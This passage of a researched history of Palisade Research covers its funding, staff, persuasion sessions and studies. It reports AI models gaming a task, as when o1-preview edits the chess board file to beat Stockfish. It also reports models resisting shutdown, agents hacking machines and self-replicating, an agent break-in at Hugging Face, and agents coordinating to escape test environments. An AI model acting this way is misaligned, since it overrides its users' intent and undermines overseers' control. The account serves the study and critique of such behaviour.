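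Some of the money must therefore belong to another year or have been counted twice. Several of the seven, such as the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, manage accounts for donors and pass on gifts under their own names, so a grant that one funder announces can appear in the tax data under another's name. Impala reports that no funder supplied half or more of Palisade's 2024 revenue, but Open Philanthropy's full grant would have been slightly over half, so it may have been paid in instalments. Either way, Palisade no longer depended on Tallinn for nearly all its funding.

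Now more financially secure, Palisade Research advertised for new kinds of staff: an executive assistant to Ladish, a content lead, an operations lead and a policy lead. The post offered salaries of roughly $70,000 to $150,000 and promised decisions by 1 December 2024. Palisade now shared its Berkeley office with MIRI. In August it had helped organise the AI Security Forum, a meeting of security researchers, AI companies' security teams and policymakers before the hacker conference DEFCON.

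Ladish had told Filan in the spring that Palisade had not yet produced any long position papers or big media projects. The content lead would now help him and Weinstein-Raun write presentations explaining the argument about AI risk to influential people, and the policy lead would develop recommendations for government. Palisade was also still looking for researchers. In *LLM Red Teaming Researcher*, an advertisement from around the release of OpenAI's o1 model, it invited applicants to pick an idea from a backlog or bring their own, run the experiment from start to finish, and write it up as a paper or a tweet.

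## From alarming demonstrations to the study of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Before 2025, most of Palisade's publications covered what people could do with AI, such as stripping a model's safeguards or slanting the content of a web page. In 2025 it turned mainly to AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a command line to take a series of actions towards a goal. Palisade measured how well agents could hack and looked for cases where they did things their users had not wanted.

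In an online discussion in December 2025, a staff member who had joined in November 2024 gave their impression that Palisade began as an organisation for "scary demos" and "cyber evals" (tests of hacking ability) and narrowed its focus as the staff engaged with the problem. The speaker was probably Eli Tyre, Palisade's head of strategy, judging by their part in choosing research topics. They deferred to Ladish on anything earlier. Another participant, apparently Ladish, defended the current research but did not discuss the early years, so this account comes from someone who missed most of them.

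The publication dates support this, since the honeypot was the only project before 2025 that dealt mainly with agents. The worry behind the work changed less. Palisade's mission statement for 2023 already mentioned permanent disempowerment, and Ladish had answered Zuckerberg by pointing to future systems. The later experiments addressed that worry directly.

Palisade's descriptions of itself changed more slowly. In March 2025, *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* (Volkov, 2025) still said that "we build demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public". By February 2026, the mission on Palisade's staff page was to help people and institutions avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents".

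The hacking tests also became more like measurements. Many used capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into prepared systems to find hidden text. In January 2025, Palisade Research reported that an agent with a simple prompting strategy solved 95% of a standard set of challenges that earlier researchers had thought needed elaborate engineering. In a live contest run with the training company Hack The Box, AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges, matching the best human teams. GPT-5 later came 25th in an elite event, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. These contests compared AI with people, but did not measure how much AI helps a human hacker, which Ladish had planned to do in 2024.

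### The chess study

The best-known early result of the new phase involved chess. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 were among the first language models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model works through problems by trial and error and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Palisade suspected that such "reasoning models" would pursue a goal even past limits that people would want them to respect.

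Alexander Bondarenko, Denis Volk, Volkov and Ladish told seven models to win against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. The models played black and entered their moves through a command line, which also gave them access to the files that ran the game. They could reason in a scratchpad before each move. According to Time, the team ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February 2025.

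OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. In one losing game, o1-preview wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and then edited the file recording the position until Stockfish resigned. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) describes how some models ran Stockfish themselves to get moves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

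The results only partly fit Palisade's hypothesis, because two newer reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, did not cheat. Volkov thought OpenAI might have tightened the models' guardrails. The same may have happened to o1-preview during the study, because it cheated more often in preliminary runs. The team left those runs out of the final figures after the rate dropped. Ladish called the numbers approximate, since developers change their models without telling anyone. Volkov said R1's measured rate was probably too low, because heavy demand made the service unstable and the team could not give the model as much time to think.

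Palisade later reported a larger effect with another OpenAI model, o3. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, Palisade wrote that "OpenAI's o1 model" tried to win by hacking, but the model that did so was o1-preview. This small error leaves out the result that complicates the story.

It is also debatable whether the models broke a rule. They were told to win, had almost no chance of doing so by ordinary play, and had a way to change the board. Palisade called what they did specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of an instruction in a way its author did not intend. The study is poor evidence that a model has hostile aims, but better evidence that a model with a hard task and broad access may do something its user would have forbidden if they had thought of it. The researchers claimed no more than this about present danger, and wrote "we are not there yet" about the film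 scenario in which AI controls all infrastructure.

### Why these results travelled further

In July 2025 Palisade reported that some reasoning models circumvented a shutdown mechanism while completing a task, even when explicitly told to let themselves be shut down.

The two studies brought Palisade more attention under its own name than anything before them. Time published the chess result as an exclusive. Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* notes that the magazine's article came out before the study, and that people began questioning the conclusions almost immediately. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, cited the chess work in talks and in an article. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, referred to the shutdown work in the New York Times. Senator Hassan had repeated the BadLlama story in 2023 without naming Palisade, but Representative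 Scott Perry named it at a House hearing.

One likely reason is that the marginal-risk objection does not work against these studies. Zuckerberg could answer BadLlama by saying that the same instructions were on the internet, but what worried people about the shutdown result was not information anyone could look up. The risk BadLlama showed also depended on a person misusing the model, whereas in the shutdown study the model did something unexpected by itself, and anyone could describe it in a sentence. Palisade had also become better at reaching officials. Dave Kasten joined in 2025 to run a permanent presence in Washington, and Palisade says it briefed dozens of policymakers that year, often on other organisations' findings.

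Perry stretched the chess result when telling the hearing that "the AI has chosen on occasion to further its goals" over those of the people who wrote the code. In the chess games, the researchers had set the goal, and the model pursued it in a surprising way.

### The cipher puzzle

Meanwhile, Palisade studied how people react to such evidence. In 2025 it held about 65 test sessions with small groups of paid participants, mostly local college students or people recruited through survey sites. Staff explained the situation in AI as they saw it, noted what confused people or met with resistance, and revised the explanation for the next group. In about three sessions, participants set the agenda with their own questions. Palisade wanted to find out what people already believed so that it could respond in videos and briefings.

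In one exercise, participants spent a minute or two thinking about how they would break a simple cipher. In a longer version, they spent ten minutes trying to break it. They then watched R1 work on the same cipher. R1 shows its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning, so participants could see it try and discard hypotheses until it found the answer, usually much faster than they had.

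An earlier version used a graduate-level mathematics problem. The model solved that too, but it did not impress people, because they could not follow the problem or the reasoning and saw it as a computer being good at computer things. With the cipher, they had just experienced for themselves what the task required. Many who had insisted that AI could not be creative or really think stopped raising that objection after the exercise.

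The staff member who described the exercise drew from it the general principle of looking for evidence that changes an audience's unspoken picture of what AI is. Surprise or fear often accompanies such a change, but the staff member saw these emotions as a sign of the change, not the goal. The principle develops Ladish's 2024 view that people reason better about a system they have watched. It also explains why an impressive demonstration can fail if its audience cannot tell what is impressive about it.

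The evidence for the principle is the staff's impression of their own sessions. The speaker admitted that many participants would probably still say AI can't be creative, and that some found the exercise unremarkable. People who stop objecting may have changed their minds or lost interest in arguing with the person paying them. A questionnaire before the session and again some weeks later would help distinguish the two.

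Palisade used similar reasoning to choose experiments. Staff took people through the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, noted the step at which those people became sceptical, and looked for something a current model had done that illustrated that step. The shutdown study grew out of an internal memo whose author asked for demonstrations of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The memo's author thought the study did not really demonstrate this, but that the result was surprising enough to share.

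### Persuasion and research

In the December 2025 discussion, a critic said Palisade's method was to keep running experiments until one looked scary. The critic reviewed its list of publications and found that almost all of those from before 2025 presented a frightening story, while few concerned agents. The critic argued that if Palisade wanted emotionally striking results, it would select frightening ones. Another participant said that one could roughly guess Palisade's findings from its opinions, which made the work look like advocacy.

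The staff member who had joined in 2024 agreed with the description of the early years and said that Palisade was moving away from such work, though not completely. Palisade had spent some staff time in 2025 on a robotics project for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and the staff member doubted that the project would demonstrate any core step of the argument. Otherwise, the staff member said, Palisade looked for results that current models could produce, that mattered to its account of how AI might escape control, and that a non-expert could understand without being misled. Misinformation and bioweapons, though alarming, did not matter to that account. The staff member added that Palisade would publish a surprising result even if it hurt its political case.

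The participant who was apparently Ladish compared Palisade to researchers who suspect that cigarettes cause cancer. Such researchers hope to show the link, and an outsider could guess their conclusions, but the participant argued that they can still do honest work if they report negative results and don't overstate positive ones. The participant had expected models to rewrite the chess board but could not predict which models would, or that some would try to replace their opponent.

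In his talk, Volkov explained how Palisade tried to make its experiments checkable. An outside service recorded every call to a language model, so nobody at Palisade could later change what a model had written. The team stored all the experimental data with the code, and software built the charts and the paper from those files. A reader who doubted a figure of 13% could trace it back to the individual judgements behind it, and from there to the recorded runs. Volkov said that a viral Twitter thread had accused Palisade of making extraordinary claims, but its author retracted the accusation after looking at the data.

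These records are strong evidence that Palisade didn't invent results or show only the most dramatic transcripts from an experiment. They do much less to answer the critic's complaint, which was about the choice of experiments. Readers can't tell from a complete record of the chess games how many other situations the team tried or considered first, whether a different game would have produced no cheating, or whether "cheating" is the right word.

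There is some evidence that Palisade does publish less frightening findings. It reported that o1 and o3-mini behaved well in the chess study, and leaving out the preliminary runs lowered the headline figure. In February 2025, Palisade and RAND reported that extra training on biology texts was unlikely to make a model a better laboratory assistant, although training on specific tasks probably would. However, in its Misalignment Bounty of October 2025, Palisade paid outsiders for examples of agents misbehaving, and gave awards to nine of 295 submissions. That is a reasonable way to collect examples, but it can't show how common such misbehavior is.

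Palisade conceded much of this in its fundraising appeal. It said that research on model behaviour mostly produces existence proofs, which show that something can happen under certain conditions but reveal little about when or why. For 2026 it planned to vary prompts, settings and model versions systematically, and to examine the internals of open-weight models. This would address part of the complaint, and Palisade would address more of it by publishing each plan before the experiment and listing the experiments it abandoned.

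### Money, video and staff

According to the appeal, dated 18 December 2025, Palisade had enough money to operate for about seven months. Its largest documented grant of the year was $1.8 million from Open Philanthropy in May. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* describes the grant's purpose in the older terms of misuse, hacking, deception and persuasion.

Palisade told donors that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match gifts up to $1,133,000. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists that amount as its total recommendation for Palisade, made up of a $928,000 matching pledge with a deadline of 31 March 2026 and a $205,000 advance. Some advances that year also depended on matching, which may explain why Palisade described the whole sum as matching funds. With the full match, the appeal would have raised about $2.27 million, more than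 Palisade spent in 2024. The appeal was meant to fund the organisation through 2026 and pay for four to seven new staff.

Palisade also had personal ties to its main early funder. Tyre supports grantmaking at the fund, according to Palisade's staff page. Nate Soares, whom Palisade had helped prepare for interviews about his book, was one of the fund's evaluators in 2025. The announcement does not show how he rated Palisade or whether he recused himself.

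The total raised is not public. Palisade's donation page, *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world*, showed $52,667 in May 2026, but it asked larger donors to get in touch directly, so most of the money may not have come through the page. Ladish was still speaking as executive director in September, so Palisade did outlast its seven months.

Some of the money was for video work, led by Petr Lebedev, formerly a writer and director at the science channel Veritasium. By December, Palisade's clips had reached 800,000 views on Instagram in little more than a month. In February 2026 Palisade published a demonstration of shutdown resistance on a physical robot, and a week later, on 19 February, it launched a YouTube channel. Its staff page that month listed 18 people, compared with three in late 2023.

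### Self-replication and the break-ins of 2026

In the appeal, Palisade had named self-replication as the next major subject, because a model that can copy itself from machine to machine is much harder to switch off. It published its study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, in May 2026. In the study, an agent finds a flaw in a web application, steals login details, and starts a working copy of a model on the machine it has entered. The copy can then attack another machine.

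Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B did this in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but they were copying Qwen's weights rather than their own. The 81% measures how well Opus could break in and install a different model. To replicate itself, Opus would first have to obtain its own weights, which Anthropic guards. Ladish had worked on the problem of guarding such weights in 2022.

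The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, thought the research was valuable but compared many such test environments to "soft jelly". He expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known techniques. The study shows that agents can complete the whole chain of steps, but not how far they would get against defenders.

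In the December discussion, the participant who was apparently Ladish wrote that he and his colleagues did not think current models posed a danger of loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) described the break-in as the kind of incident that safety researchers had warned about for years while others dismissed them as alarmist.

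Palisade does not appear to have formally revised its statement since then. Ladish's tone had already sharpened in May, when, as Futurism reports, he told The Guardian that soon no one would be able to switch off a rogue AI, because it could copy itself onto thousands of machines. In September, according to TMZ's *A.I. Expert Jeffrey Ladish Compares Rogue Bots to 'Jurassic Park' Raptors* (2026), he said that thousands of agents had broken into internal systems and that some had set up secret message boards and worked together to escape their test environments. In August, METR had found that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, so Ladish was either including other incidents or speaking imprecisely.

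Both remarks are more urgent than the December statement, but neither contradicts it. That statement was about the models of 2025, and in May Ladish still put the point of no return in the future. But the break-in makes the statement a poor guide to later models, because agents had by then got past real security without anyone telling them to.
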